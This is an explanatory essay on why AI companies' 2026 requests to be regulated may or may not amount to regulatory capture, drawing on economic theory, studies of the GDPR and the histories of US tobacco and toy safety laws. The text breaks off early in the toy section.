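# When an industry asks to be regulated: who is left out, and how to judge AI companies' proposals

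## Regulation, capture and the companies that ask for rules

In June and July 2026, the heads of three competing artificial intelligence companies asked governments in writing to regulate them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made their requests within about five weeks of one another. Their companies train some of the most capable AI models, so the rules would apply first to their own products. Firms do not usually ask for such rules, but economists have argued since the 1970s that a rule can benefit the firm that requests it if the rule keeps competitors out or costs them more than it costs that firm. The three executives gave a different reason, that the models are becoming dangerous. Both explanations can be true of the same request, so such requests take some work to judge.

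Amodei made the strictest proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test models, and the government could block a model's release. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator that the securities industry funds and the federal government oversees. Reviews would be voluntary at first, but passing one could later become a condition of entering the US market. Altman proposed, in a Financial Times op-ed, a US-led international forum that would set standards and give countries and companies that follow them access to the technology. One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which polices civilian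 nuclear energy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman wrote that the rules for what the labs build should come from "citizens and their elected representatives", in a passage reproduced by the blogger Manton Reece (2026).

All three proposals would cover only the small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compared them, also reported the worry that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff it requires.

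The timing may have a less sinister explanation. In the same weeks, the US government intervened twice without any settled procedure. An export-control order froze Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar order, agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in the interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. A company that faces improvised orders may want a written rule simply because it can plan around one, which is also a self-interested motive, but one the public may share.

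### The terms

Regulation means binding rules that a state imposes on firms and enforces. Self-regulation means rules that an industry writes, and often enforces, for its own members, sometimes with government backing, as with FINRA. The scope of a rule is the set of firms, products, activities and harms it applies to, and an exemption is anything the rule leaves out. Some exemptions are stated outright, while others come from a definition, a starting date or a threshold (a number, such as an amount of annual revenue, above which the rule applies). The second kind is easy to miss because the word "exempt" need not appear nearby.

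A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Neither term has a fixed legal meaning, so each law or proposal defines them in its own way. Many use training compute as a rough proxy for capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Amodei's proposal relies on compute, while Hassabis would have the standards body set pass marks on a changing list of tests. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so these models are poorly suited to rules that assume a company controls its product.

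### What an industry can get from the state

According to the public-interest account, governments regulate to protect people where markets fail to. For example, a patient cannot inspect a drug, and a factory does not pay for the smoke it puts over a town. On this view, rules that hurt the public either serve some other social goal or are mistakes. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued instead, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

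One of Stigler's main examples was the US quota on imported oil, which was officially justified by national defence. By his figures, it raised what Americans paid for petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. An industry strong enough to get the quota could have asked for the money instead, but a cash subsidy attracts newcomers, and the existing refiners would have had to share it with them. Established firms therefore gain more from the state's power to coerce than from its money, provided the coercion keeps newcomers out.

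Besides cash, Stigler listed control over entry, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing. He gave the most evidence on entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The federal deposit insurer had used its power over new banks to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. In trucking, would-be carriers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates while the number of licensed carriers kept falling. An industry closed to new entrants may still want price-fixing, because its existing firms can compete with each other. A trucking firm can add trucks under the licence it already holds, so competition would push rates down unless a regulator held them up.

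The example closest to a modern safety rule concerns trucks and railroads. Heavy trucks damage roads, and by the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. But Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. A truck does the same damage to the road in either case, but one that runs between two stations competes with the railroad.

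Stigler then tried to predict every state's truck weight limits from three things: the number of trucks on farms (farmers wanted heavy trucks), the average length of a rail haul (long-haul railroads had less to fear from trucks) and the share of state roads with a good surface. Each was related to the limits in the direction he expected, and together they accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But a legislature acting only in the public interest would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so Stigler's example reflects both private interests and good public reasons.

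A minority can get this past a democracy mostly because opposing it is not worth anyone's while. The oil quota cost $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, hidden in the price of fuel. Learning that the quota existed, let alone organising against it, would have taken any one driver more effort than $25 was worth. A large refiner had enough at stake to pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. A legislator who turned down ten industries would have made ten determined enemies and gained no comparable group of grateful voters. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler also drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that a small group of producers finds it easier to act together, because in a large group everyone is tempted to let the others pay. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, quoted in Technology Liberation Front (2010), called this pattern "client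 politics", in which one small interest gets most of the benefit and a great many people bear the cost.

The handful of frontier developers form a very compact group, but other organised interests also have a stake in AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose income AI threatens, and any of them might want to influence an AI regulator in its own favour.

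The theory is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Stigler's second test, on when states began to license various occupations, gave weak results, and he acknowledged that more than half the coefficients were not statistically significant. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. The oil quotas also show that the biggest firms don't always win. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market.

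Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, later offered a less absolute version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his point that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. For example, US drug makers must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which an established company can afford far more easily than a small innovator. Few people would abolish the requirement for that reason. This milder version is probably the one to start from when considering AI testing rules.

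### When to call it capture

All this is usually called regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in the 1971 article. Dal Bó's survey of the research, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), gave the term a broad and a narrow sense, and Dickinson quotes both in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). In the broad sense, it covers every way in which special interests influence state action of any form. In the narrow sense, it means regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad sense is too broad to use as an accusation, since it would also cover a patients' group that wins a safety rule.

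Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as regulation being consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture must first state what the public interest would have required, specifically enough that others could prove the claim wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

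Many accusations leave out that last point. A motive is not enough to establish it, and neither is a benefit to some firm, because almost any rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railroad president in 1892 and advised him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney predicted that the commission enforcing the act would come to share the railroads' views and shield them from the public. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it proves only that one interested lawyer expected capture.

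Historians have also rejected another famous case of alleged capture, the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to widen the broadcast band. The decision suited the existing stations, but Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, report essentially no evidence for later writers' claim that the stations quietly influenced it. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the band left as it was.

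The standard is strict, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. It is also easier for a historian to apply than for a legislator considering a draft bill, because there is no shift to measure before a law exists, and companies seldom write down an intention to harm the public. It cannot be used to determine whether the three texts of summer 2026 are cases of capture. The action is public and a motive is easy to suggest, but the other evidence the standard requires is missing. At that stage, a reader can estimate the risk of capture from who would gain and how the proposer has drafted the text.

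Capture can also be weak or strong. It is weak when it reduces a rule's benefits but still leaves the public better off than with no rule. It is strong when the public would do better to scrap or replace the rule. In Moss and Carpenter's notation, *B* is the benefits of a rule, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes a rule worth having. Without capture, the rule is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ *η*. Capture is strong if *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*. Suppose a testing law has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and *η* is zero. If large developers bend the law in their favour and the public loses 30 as a result, the public still gains 10 overall, so the capture is weak. If the loss is 50, the public is 10 worse off than with no law, so the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare. If they are right, showing that a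 rule favours big companies is usually a reason to amend it rather than drop it.

Capture can also make rules weaker. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think it is now probably much more common than the entry barriers that worried Stigler. AI policy experts had a similar fear well before the 2026 requests. The 17 interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. The channel they identified most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up. So a company that asks early for a light rule may be preventing a stricter one, and a critic who looks only for barriers against startups will not notice.

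Much industry involvement is none of these things. Regulators need to know how developers build and test models, and the developers hold most of that knowledge. Moss and Carpenter summarise work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who finds that in complex fields, relying on industry information can tilt decisions the industry's way and still serve the public better than either a ban or no regulation. Dickinson, who opposes most technology-specific laws, says dominant firms create this tilt by offering their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that rivals with a different design or less money will struggle to comply. Outsiders should therefore be able to check the industry's advice, and a rule that requires a safe result is less suspicious than one that requires the adviser's own method of reaching it.

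### Questions for any request

1. What does the proposer stand to gain, compared with what it would face otherwise? The alternative may be a harsher law or a string of improvised orders, and not the absence of rules.
2. What happened when other industries asked for rules, and whom did those laws exempt?
3. Which companies would the rule cover? The answer is usually in the definitions and thresholds.
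4. Which activities and harms fall outside it? A rule about releasing models, for instance, may not touch a developer's use of a model inside the company.
5. Can the duties stop anything? Publishing a safety plan is a duty, and so is holding back a model that fails a test, but only one of them keeps a dangerous model off the market.
6. Which other laws would the rule switch off?
7. Who enforces it? If the industry does, who pays the enforcers, and who can overrule them?
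8. Has the proposer behaved like a company that wants the rule, both in its lobbying and in what it does before any law compels it?

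## Working out what the proposer stands to gain

The companies that asked for rules in 2026 would have to spend money to comply with them. That spending alone doesn't show whether the companies would be making a sacrifice, because a company's profit also depends on what its rivals have to spend, whether customers and investors trust it, and what legislators would do otherwise.

### Making rivals pay more

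In a predatory price war, a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. This is expensive, because the large firm sells the most and so loses the most, and it may never earn the money back. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper strategy. If a firm can push up its competitors' costs, they produce less, and the firm can immediately raise its price or take more of the market. It gains even if every competitor survives. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

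Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The strategy is profitable for the dominant firm if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its average cost does. If the price rose by a dollar, the fringe would supply *s* more units and customers would buy *d* fewer. So if the strategy raises the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) by *m*, and the dominant firm's output stays the same, the price rises by *m* × *s*/(*s* + *d*).

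Suppose a rule adds $2 a unit to the fringe's costs and 50 cents to the dominant firm's, and that *s* and *d* are equal. The price rises by $1, so the dominant firm makes an extra 50 cents on each unit at its customers' expense. If customers would stop buying at the slightest increase, *d* is very large, so the price barely moves and the firm has only raised its own costs.

Frontier developers could all gain from a rule that gives none of them an edge over the others. Salop and Scheffman showed that where entry barriers already protect an industry, raising every firm's costs equally can increase the whole industry's profits, provided that marginal costs rise by more than average costs and customers have few alternatives.

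Much of the cost of an AI safety rule would be fixed, such as the cost of a security team, an annual audit and a set of documents. Fixed costs do not change the cost of serving one more customer, so prices need not move at first. But they raise the size a company must reach to break even, so some small firms close and others never start.

### A fixed cost of $10 million a year

Suppose a rule costs every developer, large or small, $10 million a year. The last column shows the effect of exempting companies with revenue below $500 million.

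| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company bears a burden 400 times as heavy as the largest. The exemption removes that burden, and several AI bills contain a size threshold for this reason. But the heaviest burden then falls on the company just above the threshold, which pays 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company does. If that company makes a profit of 10 cents on each dollar of revenue, the rule takes $10 million of its $50 million profit. A company with $499 million in revenue would have to grow to about $599 million to earn as much as it did while exempt.

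A rule that exempts startups may therefore still protect the leaders. A company with $20 billion in revenue probably has less to fear this year from a $50 million startup than from a company with $500 million or $2 billion, which the rule would still cover. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes a further problem with thresholds set in training compute, which is that the frontier keeps moving, so a fixed number comes to cover smaller firms that may lack the means to comply.

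Data on American businesses fit this pattern fairly well. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) uses occupational records to estimate the share of each employer's wage bill spent on complying with regulation. That share averaged 1.34 percent and peaked at around 500 employees. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reports that mid-sized firms' costs were 47 percent higher than those of small firms and 18 percent higher than those of large ones, and lists fixed costs, tiered rules and uneven enforcement as possible causes.

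But real compliance costs are not purely fixed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) typically cost small and medium-sized companies $1.7 million and large ones $70 million, according to survey figures in ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies*. If those amounts applied to the companies in the table, the smallest would pay 3.4 percent of its revenue and the largest 0.35 percent. That tenfold gap is serious, but much smaller than the 400-fold gap that a purely fixed cost would produce.

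### What happened to market shares

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and has become the best-studied test of whether a rule that binds every company helps the largest ones. Most of the research concerns the vendors that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 and recorded which vendors each one used. They browsed through a connection that appeared to be in France so that they would see what a European user would see.

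One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors, having mostly kept the large ones, and concentration among vendors had risen by 17 percent. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large vendors for their better products or lower legal risk. If so, a rule can favour large firms because their customers are cautious, even where small firms can afford to comply.

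By the end of 2018, vendor numbers and concentration had returned to their old levels overall. But concentration in advertising, which rose by 25.3 percent at first, was still 6.3 percent above its old level. Regulators had criticised the advertising industry most but issued it no fines until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to their old practices because they had faced no penalties. The study has no data on prices, so it cannot show whether the larger vendors used their position to charge more.

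Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found a much smaller change. They followed more than 110,000 websites for the year before the law took effect and the six months after. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. The index rose by 16 points, or 1.68 percent, from a base of about 951, but without Google there was no clear change. Google's share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent.

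Google reached fewer websites, but it lost less than others. Its share rose by 1.4 percentage points in analytics, where it had 39 percent, and fell by 1.1 points in video players. Peukert and colleagues included many less popular sites and relied mainly on data collected from California, which may explain part of the gap between 17 percent and 1.68 percent. They are also cautious about attributing the changes to the law, since other events could have coincided with it.

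Profits moved in the same direction. Chen, Frey and Presidente compared industries in 61 countries by how much of their output they sold to the EU, and summarised the work in VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*. Companies that targeted EU markets lost 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales on average. Small information technology firms lost twice the average share of profits, while large technology companies showed no significant loss. Some of the loss may have been a one-off cost of adjustment, and the figures don't include the law's value to the people whose data it protects.

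Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation*, reviewed 31 studies and reached a similar overall conclusion, that the regulation brought modest gains in privacy, fewer startups and more concentration. The French data regulator, CNIL (2025), argues that findings from advertising technology overstate the costs for the rest of the economy, because few other industries depend so heavily on personal data. AI development resembles advertising technology in one respect, because a rule on frontier models would also apply to the core of what the companies sell.

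Older evidence comes from *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, a 1983 paper in which the economist Pashigian compared American industries before and after the clean air and water laws of the early 1970s. In the 20 industries with the highest pollution-control costs, small plants' market share had been rising until 1972, when it was 30.2 percent. By 1977 it had fallen to 25 percent. Pashigian estimated that it would have been about 32 percent without the rules. Part of the reason may be that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set tighter standards for new plants than for existing ones.

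In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1985) asked whether anyone gained from the rules of the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. They separated a rule's direct effect, which is what it costs a firm, from its indirect effect, which is what the firm gains because the rule costs its competitors more. Competitors may pay more because compliance is harder for them or because inspectors enforce the rule more strictly against them. OSHA, for instance, inspected small and non-union firms more intensively.

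They used figures for US manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978, measuring the burden of EPA rules by pollution-control spending and the burden of OSHA rules by safety fines. They then tested whether the burden affected wages and profits differently in industries with larger workplaces, more union members, or more workers in the Northeast and Midwest. The effect on wages did differ. Regulation lowered pay in industries with the smallest workplaces and raised it in those with the largest.

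Bartel and Thomas's results on profits only partly support their conclusion that large, unionised northern firms were "clearly gaining wealth". With union membership and region held at their averages, regulation reduced the return on assets at every workplace size they report. It raised returns only in the most heavily unionised or most northern industries. They blame poor profit data, and suggest that workers may have captured most of the windfall. Their data also describe whole industries, so they inferred the transfer between firms rather than observing it. The study is decent evidence that a costly rule can benefit some of those it regulates, but it only weakly supports the idea that size alone is enough.

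### Gains that need not hurt a rival

Preventing a stricter law can save a company a lot of money. Suppose a company sees a 30 percent chance that a future legislature, perhaps after an accident, will pass a law costing it $1 billion. The expected loss is $300 million, so the company gains by supporting a milder law that costs it $100 million and satisfies the legislators, even if that law does nothing to competitors. The company also gets to suggest the wording while few other people are following the issue.

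The proposer may gain a single rule in place of many. The EU's legislators wanted the GDPR to harmonise privacy law across the member states, whose maximum fines had ranged from €12,000 to €600,000. The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company might reasonably accept a tougher rule if it can then build one product and hire one set of lawyers. National regulators went on enforcing the GDPR differently, though. In the United States, companies that want a single rule usually ask for preemption, meaning a federal law that blocks state laws on the same subject.

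Regulation can also help a company win customers' trust. Customers cannot inspect a model for hidden dangers and have little reason to believe a seller who vouches for its own product, so an outside certificate is more convincing. *It may be a pain in the backside but…* (2021) reports interviews with 14 senior executives at six British and Irish companies, some of which used GDPR compliance to signal that they were trustworthy.

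Investors may value the signal too. In September 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported that Anthropic was about to file for a stock market listing that would raise $100 billion and value the company at $2 trillion. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes how the two companies presented themselves as cautious market leaders just as they needed new capital. But asking for restraint can frighten investors. Global markets dipped after four leading US developers endorsed a possible pause.

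The last gain is relief from a race to release models. Two developers, for example, might each have to decide whether to test a new model for six months or release it now. Each earns $8 billion if both test but $5 billion if both rush, because customers lose confidence after a series of failures. If only one rushes, it earns $10 billion and the other earns $3 billion. Each developer earns more by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and earn $5 billion. A law that makes both test leaves each $3 billion better off.

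They could try to agree on this privately, but competitors who coordinate risk breaking antitrust law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* raises that problem even for sharing safety research. The worry is fair, because the same numbers could apply to a price-fixing cartel, whose members also want relief from a race. Whether the state should stop a race depends on who benefits from it. The state should let companies compete on price, because customers benefit. But when companies compete by cutting tests, strangers may bear the harm, and a company that asks the state to make them all stop at once is asking for something the public also wants.

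### Bootleggers and Baptists

A commercial motive alone is seldom enough to get a law passed. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and occasionally feared that he would get them removed.

Yandle's explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) starts with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because bars are their competition. The Baptists supply a public reason that a politician can repeat, and the bootleggers have money at stake. The two groups need not meet or like each other. Yandle's oldest example was a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in England to match the dimensions of London cloth, which gave London's weavers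 the protection they wanted.

In AI, the Baptists are researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from the rules. Frontier developers can be both, since the same people can have a moral conviction and own shares. Olson describes Anthropic as a company whose leaders left OpenAI over safety and honestly believe their product might destroy humanity, while they prepare what could be the largest stock listing ever.

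The theory helps to predict which laws will pass and how hard they will be to repeal, but not to judge whether they are good laws. Whether a ban on Sunday alcohol sales is wise doesn't depend on whether bootleggers or Baptists support it. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later look at the theory by an author with experience in several US administrations, adds that the moral arguments that win vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A company that wants a rule therefore has some reason to change its public argument when the government changes, and a reader can check whether it has.

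### From benefit to motive

The record of past regulation gives little support for concluding, as many critics do, that proposers are insincere because they would gain. European leaders had promised to rein in the big technology companies, but the GDPR left Google with a larger share of the market. France's regulator later fined Google €100 million and then €150 million over its use of cookies. Anyone who tried to work out who wrote that law from who gained by it would get the wrong answer. Pashigian ended his study by asking whether the owners of large plants had foreseen their advantage from the beginning, but he could not determine this from his data on market shares.

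When a company proposes a rule that benefits it, that may be only weak evidence of cynicism. Suppose nine in ten cynical companies would propose a rule that helps them, and six in ten sincere ones would too, since sincere people also prefer rules they can live with. A reader who starts out undecided should then move from 50 to 60 percent confidence that the company is cynical. Now suppose the proposal contains a clause that would hurt the proposer, such as a power to stop its training runs. If one in ten cynical companies would include it and four in ten sincere ones would, an undecided reader should put the chance of cynicism at 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that readers should look hardest at the parts of a proposal that would hurt the proposer.

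The best case against the companies holds even if they are sincere. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, has called the push for oversight a classic attempt at regulatory capture. He and Bill Gurley, another venture capitalist, argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Uncertainty about the technology strengthens the argument. Nobody knows which methods will work best in five years, so a rule that turns the leaders' present "best practices" into law, as Dickinson feared, could keep out a newcomer with better ones.

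Gavin Baker, a technology investor, takes roughly this position. By Olson's account, he said Amodei was surely sincere and added that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants AI regulated but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, sees a different advantage for the companies. She told the Associated Press, in a report ABC News carried, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons.

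In that report, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed out that her company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply counts against the suspicion that it invented the request to help its stock listing, but it could have been seeking a competitive advantage all that time. OpenAI's reply is more relevant if the pause was expensive. Neither company addresses the charge that the rules would lock in the leaders' position.

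Whether the leading developers would gain from a slowdown depends on whom it binds. If it stops only them, everyone behind them can catch up, and the leaders lose. If it also stops the followers, or keeps their models off the market, the leaders keep their lead. Sacks and Gurley are right to worry about a slowdown that covers both groups. Their objection is much weaker against a rule that applies only at the frontier and leaves followers free to reach it.

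The critics have money at stake as well. Venture capitalists invest in the companies that hope to overtake the leaders. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI models run on, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have both embraced open-weight models. So have American businesses that use cheap Chinese models and could lose access to them under a new rule. Smaller developers want to avoid the $10 million bill. Amazon also paid for a 2025 study of the GDPR's economic burden by Francesco Decarolis and Cristiana Firullo, according to MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025). The study's finding that smaller companies lost profits agrees with what Chen, Frey and Presidente found, and Amazon's payment does not make it false. If a financial interest disqualified an argument, hardly anyone with detailed knowledge of AI could take part in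 the debate on either side.

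## Laws that industries asked for, and whom they exempted

Existing laws are easier to judge than proposals, because anyone can check which companies had to comply. Critics have accused three American laws, on cigarettes, toys and meat, of favouring the largest companies in the industries they regulate. In the international phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, by contrast, the leading producer backed limits on one of its own most successful products. The toy and meat laws are poor examples of an industry asking to be regulated, but they show how a large company can benefit from a law that other people wanted.

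### Tobacco, 2009

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, spent the late 1990s in court fighting the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) attempt to regulate cigarettes. But a few weeks before the Supreme Court ruled for the tobacco companies in March 2000, Philip Morris announced that it was open to some regulation.

Barker (2009), in *Thank You for Regulating*, traces the change to Philip Morris's troubles in the 1990s. Tobacco executives had told Congress under oath in 1994 that cigarettes were not addictive. The four largest manufacturers agreed to a $206 billion settlement with the states in 1998, and Philip Morris lost $83.2 billion in market value over that year and the next. The company thought regulation was inevitable and expected better terms from a Republican Congress than from a Democratic one. A federal law might also replace differing state and local rules, defuse lawsuits and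 keep new companies out of the market.

Some executives wondered whether regulation could strengthen Philip Morris's dominance over its rivals, according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes*. In public, the company's chief executive, Michael Szymanczyk, argued that without the FDA it had no "accepted and official external process to review our work".

Philip Morris helped to write the bills. It publicly criticised two early ones while privately gathering support for them, because it did not want to appear to dictate terms to Congress. One draft in 2000 would have left people free to sue cigarette companies for damages under state law. The company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill with such a provision. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes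 the law that Congress passed in June 2009 as a compromise between Philip Morris and anti-smoking organisations.

R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the bill. Philip Morris had about 51 percent of the US market and Reynolds about 28 percent, according to Investor's Business Daily. Limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win smokers away from Philip Morris's Marlboro. A Reynolds spokesman called the bill "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

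Barker is not fully convinced by this explanation. Less advertising would probably shrink the whole cigarette market, and the 1998 settlement had already closed most advertising outlets. Philip Morris could still have sold more cigarettes if its market share grew enough. If the market shrank by 5 percent, the company would need to raise its share from 51 to about 54 percent to sell as many as before.

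Public health experts were split as well. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids thought the bill might save millions of lives. Alan Blum, a doctor who studies the tobacco industry, called it a godsend for Philip Morris. The head of the FDA at the time did not want the agency to regulate tobacco, and warned that smokers might take its regulation as a sign that cigarettes were safe.

The law let any tobacco product on sale in the United States on February 15, 2007 stay on sale without a review. Sponsors had introduced an earlier version of the bill in the House of Representatives that day, so they may have chosen the date to stop companies from rushing out new products before the law passed. Any product introduced later counts as new, including an old cigarette with a different design, ingredient or nicotine content.

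The U.S. Code's *Application for review of certain tobacco products* gives the maker of a new product two main routes to market. The maker can show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one on sale on the cut-off date, meaning that it has the same characteristics or that its differences raise no different questions of public health. Otherwise the maker must file a full application and show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must then consider the smokers who might quit and the non-smokers who might start.

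If a product reached the market between the cut-off date and March 22, 2011, and its manufacturer filed an equivalence report by the end of that period, it could stay on sale unless the FDA ruled against it. Later products could not be sold until the FDA ruled in their favour. Slow FDA decisions therefore favoured the earlier products over the later ones.

Ordinary cigarettes could hardly have passed the full review. They contribute to more than 400,000 American deaths a year, and Barker cites a public health expert who said tobacco would never reach the market if it were a new product. So the law let the most dangerous products skip a review that less harmful new products might have to undergo. It also barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero.

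The cut-off date protected Philip Morris and its established rivals equally against newcomers, since it covered Camel in the same way as Marlboro. This protection became more important in 2016, when the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes and other products that the law had not originally covered, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* explains. Any e-cigarette that had not been on the market in February 2007 then counted as new.

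### Menthol and clove

The same law banned cigarettes with a characterising flavour other than tobacco or menthol. The U.S. Code lists the banned flavours, including strawberry, chocolate and clove. The ban was meant to stop teenagers from starting to smoke, since sweet or spicy flavours hide the harshness of the smoke, but menthol hides it too. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of cigarettes smoked in the United States, and American companies made most of them, while clove cigarettes came mainly from Indonesia.

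Indonesia took the United States to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules forbid a country to treat imports worse than similar domestic products. The United States replied that millions of adults smoked menthol cigarettes. It said a ban on these cigarettes might create a black market and overwhelm the health care system with people trying to cope with their addiction.

The first WTO panel was not persuaded and found that the ban imposed costs on foreign producers but not on any American company, as the WTO Appellate Body records. The United States contested that finding on appeal and lost the main point in April 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* explains that the appeal judges accepted that a country may treat products differently for the sake of public health, but menthol cigarettes had the same feature that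 led Congress to ban clove cigarettes. The judges also doubted that banning menthol would create a black market and overwhelm clinics, because menthol smokers could still get nicotine from ordinary cigarettes.

After the ruling, the two countries eventually settled, and the ban on clove and other flavoured cigarettes stayed in place, according to The Hill's *US, Indonesia settle fight over clove cigarettes*. Indonesia withdrew its request to retaliate against American trade. Among other commitments, the United States promised not to discriminate arbitrarily against Indonesian cigars and cigarillos, Tobacco Control Laws' *Indonesia v. United States* reports. The law let the FDA act against menthol later, but the menthol exception was still in the US Code in September 2025.

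Still, the 2009 law was probably better than nothing. Even severe critics like Glantz and colleagues credit it with large graphic warnings, limits on marketing to young people and a power to make companies remove harmful ingredients. They also note that even a perfect public health law would have benefited Philip Morris, because any law that froze the market would help the market leader. The menthol exception and the cut-off date are therefore much better evidence against the law than the company's gain.

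### Toys, 2008

In 2007 companies recalled many toys contaminated with lead. Six of the recalls involved toys made by Mattel, the largest American toy maker, or its subsidiary Fisher-Price. Congress responded the next year with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, a group of chemicals used to soften plastic. The act also required companies of every size to have an outside laboratory test their products for children aged 12 and under.

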